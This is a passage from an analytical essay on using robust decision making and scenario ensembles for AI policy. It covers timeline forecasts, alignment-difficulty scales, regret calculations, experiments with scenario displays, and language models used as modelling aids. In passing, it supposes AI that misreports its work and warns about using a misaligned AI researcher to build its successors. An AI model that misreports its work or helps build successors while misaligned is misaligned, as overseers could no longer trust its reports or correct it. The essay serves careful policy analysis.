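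| Inputs | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Required uplift of 32 (the full model's median) | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months (from surveys of Anthropic staff) | 15 | November 2027 |
| Current uplift of 4 (from an Anthropic staff survey) | 13 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.04 (Kokotajlo's rough lower bound) | 44 | April 2030 |

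The least certain input here is how much AI currently speeds up engineers' work. Kokotajlo's lower bound came from a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. A company would struggle to tell whether its engineers were working 4 per cent or 20 per cent faster, but this difference alone moves the forecast date by almost a year. Better measurement could therefore narrow the range even if disagreements about the future remain.

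The three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But Kokotajlo guessed the inputs for all three. The group acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their views, although they tried not to look at the results first. Lifland did look at the simplified model's results before setting his uplift inputs. Agreement between the methods is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three separate teams would be.

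### When the shape of the curve matters more than the range

*AI 2027* came with an earlier timeline model, which the blogger titotal criticised at length in 2025. One of the main targets was its superexponential curve, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. Such a curve reaches infinity by a fixed date, so it passes any threshold by then, however high. Other critics added that the model only formalised its makers' beliefs, so it would not persuade anyone who already doubted a near-term intelligence explosion.

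The arithmetic explains why the curve matters so much. If the first doubling takes *d* years and each later one takes a fraction *q* of the time of the one before, *n* doublings take

*d* × (1 − *q*<sup>*n*</sup>) / (1 − *q*) years.

The table shows the result when the first doubling takes six months.

| Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 6 months | Each takes 5% less time | Each takes 10% less time |
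|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 years | 4.0 years | 3.3 years |
| 20 | 10 years | 6.4 years | 4.4 years |
| 40 | 20 years | 8.7 years | 4.9 years |
| Infinitely many | Never | 10 years | 5 years |

Kokotajlo has wondered whether an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of one month or 100 years. The longer horizon is 1,200 times the shorter, a difference of about ten doublings. Going from 10 doublings to 20 adds five years if the doubling time is constant, but only about one year if each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. An analyst who sampled the required horizon over this range but used only the steepest curve would get a narrow spread of dates and might think the timeline was well understood.

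The AI Futures Project argues for a superexponential curve on theoretical grounds. If AI eventually outperforms people at tasks of every length, the time horizon has to become infinite at some point. This is a good reason to expect the curve to steepen, but it doesn't show when or how quickly. When Kokotajlo switched to a plain exponential and kept his other inputs the same, his forecast for the Automated Coder shifted from 2029 to 2034. With the faster, more recent doubling time of about four months, the plain exponential gave 2030.

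The forecasters worked with titotal on the criticisms and replaced the model in December 2025. At Lifland's median settings, the new model put a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone, in December 2031, compared with January 2027 in the old model with the superexponential curve. The AI Futures Project gives a rough breakdown of the five-year difference.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
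| New estimates of various inputs, mostly about time horizons | About 1 year |
| Less help from AI before it fully automates coding | About 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Including the computing power needed for experiments | About 1 year |

About three of the five years came from changes to how the model works. The forecasters said they had not realised that the old model assumed software improvements don't get harder to find. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research in the meantime. Drawing a larger sample from the model would not have revealed either problem.

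### What the 2026 evidence did to the ranges

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* then moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder back from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The August update changed little. In November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation of Anthropic.

METR estimated that the combined benchmark score of Anthropic's internal models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. *前OpenAI研究员改口*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reports a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It thought faster growth in computing power couldn't explain the change, but the public report leaves out the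 evidence for this.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. This is roughly 1 plus 80 per cent of the extra 0.9. Applying the same 80 per cent share to METR's alternative estimates would give about 1.1 to 2.5. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November below 4 per cent.

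An analyst who had used the middle 90 per cent of the August forecast as the parameter range would therefore have excluded the value that the same forecasters inferred in November. This is a strong reason to set ranges wider than any one team's forecast, though METR's estimate could still turn out to be too high.

Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulations that matched the new figure. This resembles reweighting an ensemble by people's beliefs and has the same weakness when few runs match. Fewer than 40 out of 1,000 runs would have been left. They also tried several simpler methods.

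| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the share of research that Anthropic automates | Late 2027 |
| Trend in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

All the forecasters now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. The acceleration was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. The old model's builders had corrected real mistakes in it, but the corrections moved the date away from what they now expect. A model with known faults can still give a better answer than its replacement if the replacement leaves out something else. Analysts could therefore keep several models in an ensemble, including ones their builders have replaced.

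Other informed people disagree with the new date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the forecasters were right to move towards earlier dates but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. This is close to the reasoning behind RDM, although he considers only two futures and does not generate them by computer.

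All of these dates apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI down. Since August, the AI Futures Project has explicitly forecast how soon AI could arrive if development goes as fast as is technically possible. Analysts testing a pause should treat the technically possible date as an uncertainty and the pause as a policy lever. Using a forecast that already allows for a likely government slowdown would count the pause twice.

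### Scales of alignment difficulty

Alignment difficulty has no comparable set of models, but people have tried to order the range of opinion. *Core Views on AI Safety* (Anthropic, 2023) describes three cases. In the optimistic case, existing techniques are largely sufficient to prevent catastrophic failures. In the intermediate case, catastrophe is a real possibility, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it. In the pessimistic case, nobody can reliably control a system much more capable than its makers, so developers should not build one.

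In the same year, Sammy Martin proposed a finer scale with ten levels. At the easy end, AI systems are aligned more or less by default. The next levels need increasingly demanding techniques, such as training on human feedback and, further up, methods for supervising systems whose work people can't easily check. At the tenth level, alignment is effectively impossible.

These scales help people find where they disagree. If one person expects human feedback to be enough for alignment and another thinks only a new scientific theory would do, they can look for evidence about where each technique stops working. However, the levels only rank difficulty. Level 6 is harder than level 3 but not necessarily twice as hard, and the step from 3 to 4 may be much smaller than the step from 8 to 9.

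Because a model needs numerical inputs, an analyst has to convert each level into an amount of work. Suppose two analysts draw levels 1 to 10 equally often, and both assume, for the sake of argument, that even the top level takes a finite 20 research-years. The first assumes that each level takes two research-years more than the one below, while the second assumes that it takes twice as much work. The range of *T*, strategies A and B, and their costs are the same as before.

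| Work needed | A fails | Only B succeeds | Average regret of A | Average regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each level adds 2 research-years | 45% | 27% | 24.3 | 7.3 |
| Each level doubles the work | 14.75% | 9% | 8.1 | 9.1 |

The first analyst would recommend B and the second would recommend A, although they agree about how likely each level is. The doubling rule puts most levels below two research-years, where strategy A always succeeds. No evidence supports either conversion.

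A scale of research-years also can't represent the possibility that alignment is impossible. The analyst could add a yes-or-no input for whether alignment is possible, but this would change what some strategies mean. If the answer is no, Strategy C, the pause until the research is finished, would become permanent, and the analyst would have to decide how bad it would be to give up advanced AI for good.

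### What would have to link difficulty to an outcome

A model that measures alignment difficulty in research-years also needs assumptions about how a strategy produces research, how that research makes systems safer, and what happens if the work is incomplete. Each assumption can change the recommendation.

In the two-input model, doubling the pace of research halves the time it takes. That may not hold if some of the work has to happen in order, for instance if researchers must wait for the results of one experiment before designing the next. If strategy B can't speed up half of the work, a problem that takes 20 years at today's pace would take 15 under B, not 10. The share of futures in which only B succeeds then falls from 24.5 to 12.3 per cent, just above the 10 per cent at which B stops being worthwhile.

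AI could also do some of the alignment research. Suppose it makes researchers five times as productive in the last year before the timeline ends. Strategy A then produces *T* + 4 research-years and fails in 24.5 per cent of futures instead of 40.5. But this assumes that people can trust and check the work of an AI they haven't yet aligned. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and warn that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. In a model, the same input could therefore help in some futures and cause failure in others.

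Whether developers adopt a method matters as much as whether it exists. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments in which groups had to contribute money to avoid a climate catastrophe. When people didn't know where the dangerous threshold was, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. If AI companies behave the same way, uncertainty about alignment difficulty would reduce the effort they put in. A model in which a government sets the level of effort would leave out this effect.

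The loss may not jump from 0 to 100 when research falls short. An almost finished method might prevent most accidents, or it might hide problems until they become serious. Analysts would have to try both possibilities because nobody has observed either in a system more capable than its makers.

### Whether difficulty depends on the timeline

A Latin hypercube sample pairs short timelines with easy alignment as often as with hard alignment. Treating the two inputs as independent is convenient, but there are several reasons to doubt that they are.

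Short timelines could be correlated with either easier or harder alignment. An AI that arrives soon will probably resemble today's systems, so today's safety methods are more likely to work on it. But AI may also arrive soon because it has begun to improve itself quickly, which would leave researchers little chance to learn from intermediate systems.

Difficult alignment can also lengthen the timeline directly. Brendan Halstead, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, thinks alignment may become a bottleneck for the Automated Coder. For example, a company can't replace its engineers with AI that misreports its work, so progress could slow until researchers fix the problem.

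Governments and companies may also respond to alignment difficulty. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts can change what they predict, for instance by attracting investment or prompting regulation. Lifland and colleagues used their forecast for 2027 to call for an industry-wide pause. If short timelines and evidence of hard alignment lead to a pause, the most dangerous combinations will be less common in reality than in an ensemble that samples timelines and difficulty independently.

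The two-input model shows how much the pairing of *T* and *D* matters. In every row below, *T* is spread evenly from 2 to 22 years and *D* evenly from 0 to 20, and only the pairing differs.

| Pairing | A fails | Only B succeeds | Average regret of A | Average regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40.5% | 24.5% | 22.05 | 7.55 |
| Longer timelines always mean harder alignment (*D* = *T* − 2) | 0% | 0% | 0 | 10 |
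| Shorter timelines always mean harder alignment (*D* = 22 − *T*) | 45% | 18.3% | 16.5 | 8.17 |

In the second row, the research always finishes two years early, so strategy B's cost brings no benefit in any future. Real dependence would be weaker. If more than about 59 per cent of futures followed the second row and the rest were independent, strategy A would have the lower average regret.

The failure rate is higher in the third row than under independent sampling, but B's advantage is smaller. Many of the extra failures involve timelines so short and alignment so hard that doubling the pace of research doesn't help. Someone who believed in this kind of dependence might therefore look for a strategy that lengthens the timeline.

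Timeline forecasters already face a similar question about two of their outputs. In the AI Futures Project's 2025 model, 17 per cent of all simulations had a self-improvement ratio *b* below 0.7, compared with 35 per cent of those in which a superhuman coder arrived in 2027. This link exists partly because the forecasters specified correlations between the inputs. Kokotajlo wasn't sure the link was right. He thought a later arrival might lead to an extremely fast takeoff, because developers would have accumulated vast amounts of computing power by then.

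Treating timelines and alignment difficulty as independent is a substantive assumption, even when people dispute whether the dependence is positive or negative. An analyst can run the ensemble with positive, negative and no dependence, and report whether the recommendation changes. If it does, it is better to model a shared cause, which people can debate more easily than a correlation. For instance, the analyst could sample how closely advanced AI will resemble today's systems and let that affect both the timeline and the difficulty.

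### Proposals to apply RDM to AI

Several people have proposed using these methods for AI policy. A series of online posts in 2023 outlined an agent-based model, which simulates how actors such as governments, AI developers and users follow their own rules and react to one another. An algorithm would search for combinations of policies that do well on several measures, then test them over tens of thousands of futures. The posts warned against simply borrowing a standard climate-economy model, because such models assume markets in equilibrium and people with perfect foresight. They covered fairness and existential risk, but were deliberately rough and contained no working simulation.

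Another online proposal, from 2026, suggested using the EMA Workbench to build an open-source model, and perhaps setting up a consultancy to adapt it for individual think tanks. Its author wanted to include events such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, the response of chip factories there, and changes of government in Washington. Each policy would come with signposts, which are observable events that trigger a change of plan. The author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance.

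The author expected no major obstacle to applying a proven method to a new field, which seems too optimistic. RDM has worked best in fields such as water planning, where engineers already had models of rivers and reservoirs and the dispute was mostly about the inputs. For AI, the dispute is also about the model. A simulation of how governments would react to a blockade would rest mainly on its builders' judgement, much as a written scenario does.

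The proposal also creates a risk that many think tanks will adapt the same base model and all miss the same danger, whereas groups that work separately tend to make different mistakes. Publishing several competing models would reduce this risk but take much more work.

Mengesha also recommends RDM as an alternative to policies that depend on contested forecasts. He proposes a registry of responses. A public authority would maintain a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel with rotating members, and AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans stating what they would do in each scenario and what would trigger it. This could reveal that two organisations are each relying on the other to act first. But the panel would still pick the scenarios by judgement unless it used an ensemble to find them.

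No completed RDM study of an AI strategy appears to have been published by early December 2026. The closest tool may be the AI Futures Project's model, which runs many simulations with uncertain inputs. Since August it has also explicitly modeled the leading AI training run, so the group can estimate how policies that limit computing power would affect progress. The model could therefore supply an RDM study with both the timeline and one important policy lever.

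The missing parts are a measure of alignment difficulty, a way to estimate the losses from unfinished safety research, and a comparison of several strategies over the same futures. A small first study could use dates from two or three competing timeline models, try several ways of converting difficulty into research-years, and compare a handful of policies under different assumptions about how the inputs depend on each other. Most of the effort would go into the conversions, because nobody has yet proposed a defensible unit for alignment difficulty, while a published timeline model can be rerun in an afternoon.

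## Whether computed scenarios improve decisions

A sound ensemble is of little use if it doesn't help officials make better decisions, and researchers have seldom tested whether it does. *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (Maven's Notebook, 2023) reports a talk in which Andrew Parker, a behavioural scientist at RAND, gave some reasons for this: few people make such decisions, their time is expensive, and their work is hard to reproduce in an experiment.

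### Experiments with users

In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery that would balance economic and environmental aims. The researchers randomly assigned participants to explore the options on a computer dashboard showing either several scenarios without probabilities or forecasts with probabilities. According to Parker, who worked on the study, 18 of the 79 possible policy combinations had a relatively high expected value. The researchers had designed five of those 18 to perform well over a wide range of futures.

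Both groups explored the options similarly and were equally good at finding strategies with a high expected value. But the scenario group chose robust strategies significantly more often, largely because its members paid more attention to the worst futures. People in the forecast group were more likely to agree that they had tended to imagine one future and plan for it.

The robust strategies all had a high expected value, so people who chose them probably gave up little on average. But a robust strategy can do worse on average than the alternatives. For instance, if strategy B, which doubles the pace of alignment research, had a cost of 30, it would have a higher average regret than strategy A but still a lower maximum regret. A display that draws attention to the worst futures could then lead people to choose protection that isn't worth its cost.

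Gong and colleagues compared scenarios with forecasts, so their results don't show whether computed scenarios work better than written ones. A few well-chosen stories might have drawn just as much attention to the worst cases. Both groups had the same fishery and options, yet the display changed what they chose. An analyst can therefore influence a decision through the display, even after fixing the model, the ranges and the failure threshold.

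The earlier *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments that directly examined scenario discovery, using boxes with rotated axes like those that PCA-PRIM produces. Rotation made the scenarios simpler and more accurate, which participants liked mainly when the combined inputs were similar in kind. People would therefore probably accept *D* − *T*, the gap between alignment difficulty and the timeline, more readily than a sum of unlike inputs.

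Parker and colleagues also interviewed experts about scenarios from both sources. The experts found the qualitative scenarios easier to understand and most useful for scoping, or deciding what an analysis should cover. They thought the computed scenarios contained more relevant information and were more useful for understanding trade-offs and making choices.

These are opinions about usefulness, and an expert can find a scenario informative and still choose badly. But the opinion about scoping matters because people use discretion when they scope a model, which means deciding what inputs and mechanisms it will contain. If written scenarios help people think about scope, analysts have a good reason to write a few before building the model.

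A more direct test would use one model and one decision. Some officials would see a few futures picked by an algorithm, and others would see a few picked by a person. Researchers could then compare what the officials chose, how well they understood the risks and how far they trusted the analysis. If several people each picked a set, the test would also show how much the decision depends on who picks the futures.

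### What a story can hold that a parameter sweep misses

In June 2026, eight people, including researchers, investors and think-tank staff, published *Europe 2031*, a story about a young official in Brussels and her friend, an entrepreneur in Silicon Valley. In it, Europe loses access to the most advanced AI models by 2029. Within days of publication, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict access to its most advanced models for users outside the United States.

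Jahangir (2026) interviewed co-author Maximilian Negele for Tech Policy Press in *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*. Negele said that many people in AI governance had expected such restrictions at some point, but the speed had surprised the group. The restriction also came about slightly differently than in the story. He thought the government had real security concerns but also wanted to teach Anthropic a lesson.

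An ensemble that varied only the timeline and alignment difficulty would not have included this event, because neither input describes who may use a model. A writer can add a restriction in one sentence, but a modeller has to decide what triggers it, whom it affects and how long it lasts. A rule that governments restrict any model above a certain level of ability is fairly easy to represent, while a quarrel between a government and one company is much harder.

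Once someone has thought of the event, though, an ensemble can handle uncertainty about its date better than a single story can. Suppose Europe could protect itself with a two-year programme starting in mid-2026. The programme would finish in time in the written scenario, but far too late if the restriction came in June 2026. An ensemble that varied the date would show that the programme fails whenever the restriction comes before mid-2028.

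The match between the story and the real event is only weak evidence that written scenarios work. The story's date was wrong by about three years, the idea was already common among specialists, and people remember successful predictions more easily than failed ones.

The other guest, Frederike Kaltheuner, an adviser to the AI Now Institute, had no part in writing the story and criticised its reliance on a single scenario. One of the story's recommendations is that Europe should have about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power by 2031. She said this would take as much extra electricity as Germany used in 2024. The recommendation assumes that larger models keep getting better, that the leading models have a decisive advantage, and that most of the economic value comes from them. Kaltheuner thinks all of this could be true, but that models might also become interchangeable, which would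 make other measures more sensible. She wants policymakers to work out which measures suit each possibility.

An analyst could do much of this with an ensemble by turning each assumption into an input. But Negele and Kaltheuner also disagree about how a government would behave, which would be harder to sample. Negele thinks data centres on European soil would give Europe leverage, because it could threaten to shut them down if the US restricted access to models. Kaltheuner doubts that this would be enough protection, given that the US administration has made decisions that harm its own economy. Running one bargaining model thousands of times wouldn't show who is right.

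People who list events for a model can also miss some because of how they meet. In his talk, Parker described *production blocking*, in which people discussing someone else's idea aren't coming up with their own, so a group produces fewer ideas than its members would separately. His remedies, according to Maven's Notebook, include having people write their lists alone before discussing them and bringing in people with different backgrounds.

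### Choosing a few futures from an ensemble

Analysts can combine the two methods by computing an ensemble, picking a few of its futures and writing a story for each. In 2016, Carlsen and colleagues proposed picking futures in which the strategy fails (vulnerability) and which differ from one another as much as possible (diversity).

The two-input model shows why an analyst needs to consider both whether a strategy fails in the chosen futures and how much those futures differ. If the analyst picked the three futures out of 1,000 in which strategy A left the research furthest from finished, all three would typically have timelines under four years and need more than 18 research-years, so they would be nearly the same scenario. If the analyst ignored failure and picked the four futures that were furthest apart, each would have both inputs near the ends of their ranges, and strategy A would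 fail in only one of them.

Spreading three choices across the region where strategy A fails gives a more useful set.

| Future | *T* (years) | *D* (research-years) | Research-years unfinished under A | Does B succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early AI, easier alignment | 3 | 5 | 2 | Yes |
| Early AI, hard alignment | 3 | 19 | 16 | No |
| Late AI, hard alignment | 17 | 19 | 2 | Yes |

Only the second of these futures falls in the box with *T* up to 12 and *D* of at least 8. An official who read a story about that future alone might conclude that doubling the pace of research is pointless, even though doubling it would have been enough in the other two.

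The writer still has to explain how each future comes about. The numbers for the third future don't show why 17 years weren't enough. Governments may have cut the funding, or researchers may have spent a decade on a method that didn't work, and the two causes suggest different remedies. The writer can no longer leave out a future because it is inconvenient, but can still choose a cause that makes a favoured remedy look good.

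Two futures with the same end state may also differ in how they reach it. *Simulation-Based Generation and Analysis of Multidimensional Future Scenarios with Time Series Clustering* extends scenario discovery to several outcomes that change over time. It also offers ways to evaluate the resulting scenarios, a task it describes as neglected.

### Event chains from automated planning

A computer can also put together the sequence of events. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) does this with automated planning, a branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which change the situation. For example, a threat can turn a tense relationship between two countries into a hostile one, and an attack can turn a hostile one into a war. A planner normally looks for a way to reach a goal, but Polyscene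 has no goal, so it searches the chains of events up to a set length and returns one for each distinct outcome.

It also rejects chains that break certain rules. Each action must serve the interests of whoever takes it, respond to someone else's action, or set up a later action that does either. The events must be connected. By the end, something the user cares about must have changed, and the outcome must differ from what the user expected.

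For one test, Abdelwahed and colleagues used news data and other records to describe relations among China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States on 1 January 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 32,768 possible combinations of war and peace. With at most five events, Polyscene produced eight narratives. Across these, five pairs went to war. Three of those pairs had fought by 1 January 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. None of the other ten pairs had fought by then.

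Five pairs picked at random would include all three wars only about 2 per cent of the time. But the starting data already classed seven pairs as hostile or tense, including all three that went to war. Narrowing seven pairs to five is useful but much less impressive. The researchers also chose the six countries after the wars had happened, and they present the comparison with later events as an illustration, not a standalone test.

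The narratives were less accurate about how the wars began. In the one that ends with Russia attacking Ukraine, Ukraine first appeals to Iran for support, although the starting data classify Iran as hostile to Ukraine. In another, Iran masses forces against the United States and strikes first. In reality, the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran then fired missiles at a US base. A government that used these narratives to choose warning signs might watch for the wrong ones.

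The rule about unexpected outcomes would also bias a test of strategies. The expected outcome was peace, so all eight narratives end with at least one war, and preparing for war would look sensible in all of them. Wack avoided this problem at Shell by always including a surprise-free scenario.

A second test covered how disruptions to shipping could affect a manufacturer's stock of parts. The narratives for the Suez Canal included the diversion of container ships that began in December 2023, although the actual cause was attacks on ships, not a blocked canal as in the narratives. They did not include the production stops at European plants of Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin in January 2024. A factory in the model stops only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock, which exceeds the limit of five events. Even with a limit of seven, the search found no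 new outcomes.

More computing power might fix that omission, but it couldn't add routes missing from the model. When drought reduced traffic through the Panama Canal, the shipping company Maersk moved some cargo across Panama by rail. The model had no railway, so Polyscene couldn't have produced this response with any number of events.

People wrote all the event types that Polyscene could use, 65 for the conflict test and 17 for shipping. They had less discretion over the conflict events because they could follow an existing classification of political events. For shipping, they drew on several sources and decided the preconditions and effects themselves.

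### Language models as model builders and expert panels

Language models may help people write such models faster and notice what they have left out. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) tried this with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant, using a procedure with four steps:

1. The language model turns a plain description of a problem into a list of decisions, uncertainties, relationships and objectives.
2. It suggests how different groups would see the problem. For a polluted lake, these might be the government, residents and factory owners.
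3. It combines the viewpoints that the researchers select into one model.
4. It writes the model as a program that the EMA Workbench can run.

People check each step's result and ask for corrections. The researchers tried the procedure on a lake pollution problem and on a wind-power producer's bids in an electricity market, and got acceptable models after a few rounds of corrections. But they judged the results against descriptions they had already written, which real users may not have. If a team's description left out government restrictions on AI models, a program that also left out those restrictions would pass the same checks.

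Pei and colleagues chose the Instant version of ChatGPT 5.2 partly because the Thinking version kept adding components that weren't in the description. Such additions get in the way of reproducing a known problem, but they could help a team find what it has overlooked.

Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, gave a language model a larger role by having it supply the expert judgements too. Gemini 3 Flash Preview played five experts on Germany's energy transition. The simulated experts agreed on 15 factors with three states each, such as low, medium or high public acceptance. They then scored, from −3 to +3, how much each state of one factor hinders or helps each state of the others. Under this method, called cross-impact balance, a combination of states is consistent if every factor is in the state that the other factors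 support most.

A computer then ran this system 10,000 times from 2025 to 2050, with random disturbances. The same language model played ten stakeholders, who compared four of the resulting pathways and chose one. It then played three modelling experts, who turned that pathway into numbers.

Ross and Ross first selected from the 10,000 runs for frequency and diversity, whereas Carlsen and colleagues would have selected for vulnerability and diversity. Ross and Ross also screened out pathways that slid back after improving or that made large sudden jumps without a credible explanation, and they told the stakeholders to prefer pathways that reach net-zero emissions by 2050. These choices are reasonable for someone who needs a central case for an energy model. But someone testing whether a policy would still work in unfavorable conditions would want to keep many of the pathways that the screening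 removed, although a later step adds two to four extreme cases for 2050.

The simulated panel has some advantages over a human one. Ross and Ross kept more than 250,000 words of transcripts, so a critic can look up the reasoning behind any score. They expect the method to produce new scenarios in days instead of months, which would let analysts repeat the exercise with different panels and see whether the result changes.

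One language model simulated all five experts, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people with separate careers and sources. The instructions told them to argue and not to agree too quickly, but the same model produced all their objections. Ross and Ross suggest using several language models instead. They present the German case as a proof of concept. A comparison with a human panel on the same question would show how closely the simulated judgements match those of real experts.

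These two uses of language models affect analyst discretion differently. The procedure of Pei and colleagues produces an ordinary program, which critics can read, change and run over other ranges. Whoever writes the instructions for a simulated panel can steer its opinions towards a particular kind of scenario. An analyst could also keep trying new panels until one gave the desired answer, as with repeated sampling.

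Abdelwahed and colleagues don't use language models to write narratives, because the results are often inconsistent and can contain invented facts. But language models could help build the list of events that limits Polyscene. Pei and colleagues describe earlier work in which language models translated plain descriptions into the formal languages that planning software uses. A language model could suggest events such as moving cargo across Panama by rail or restricting who may use an AI model. The team would accept or reject each suggestion, and the software would compute which chains of events were possible. If the team also published the rejected events with its reasons, critics could check whether it had left out anything important.
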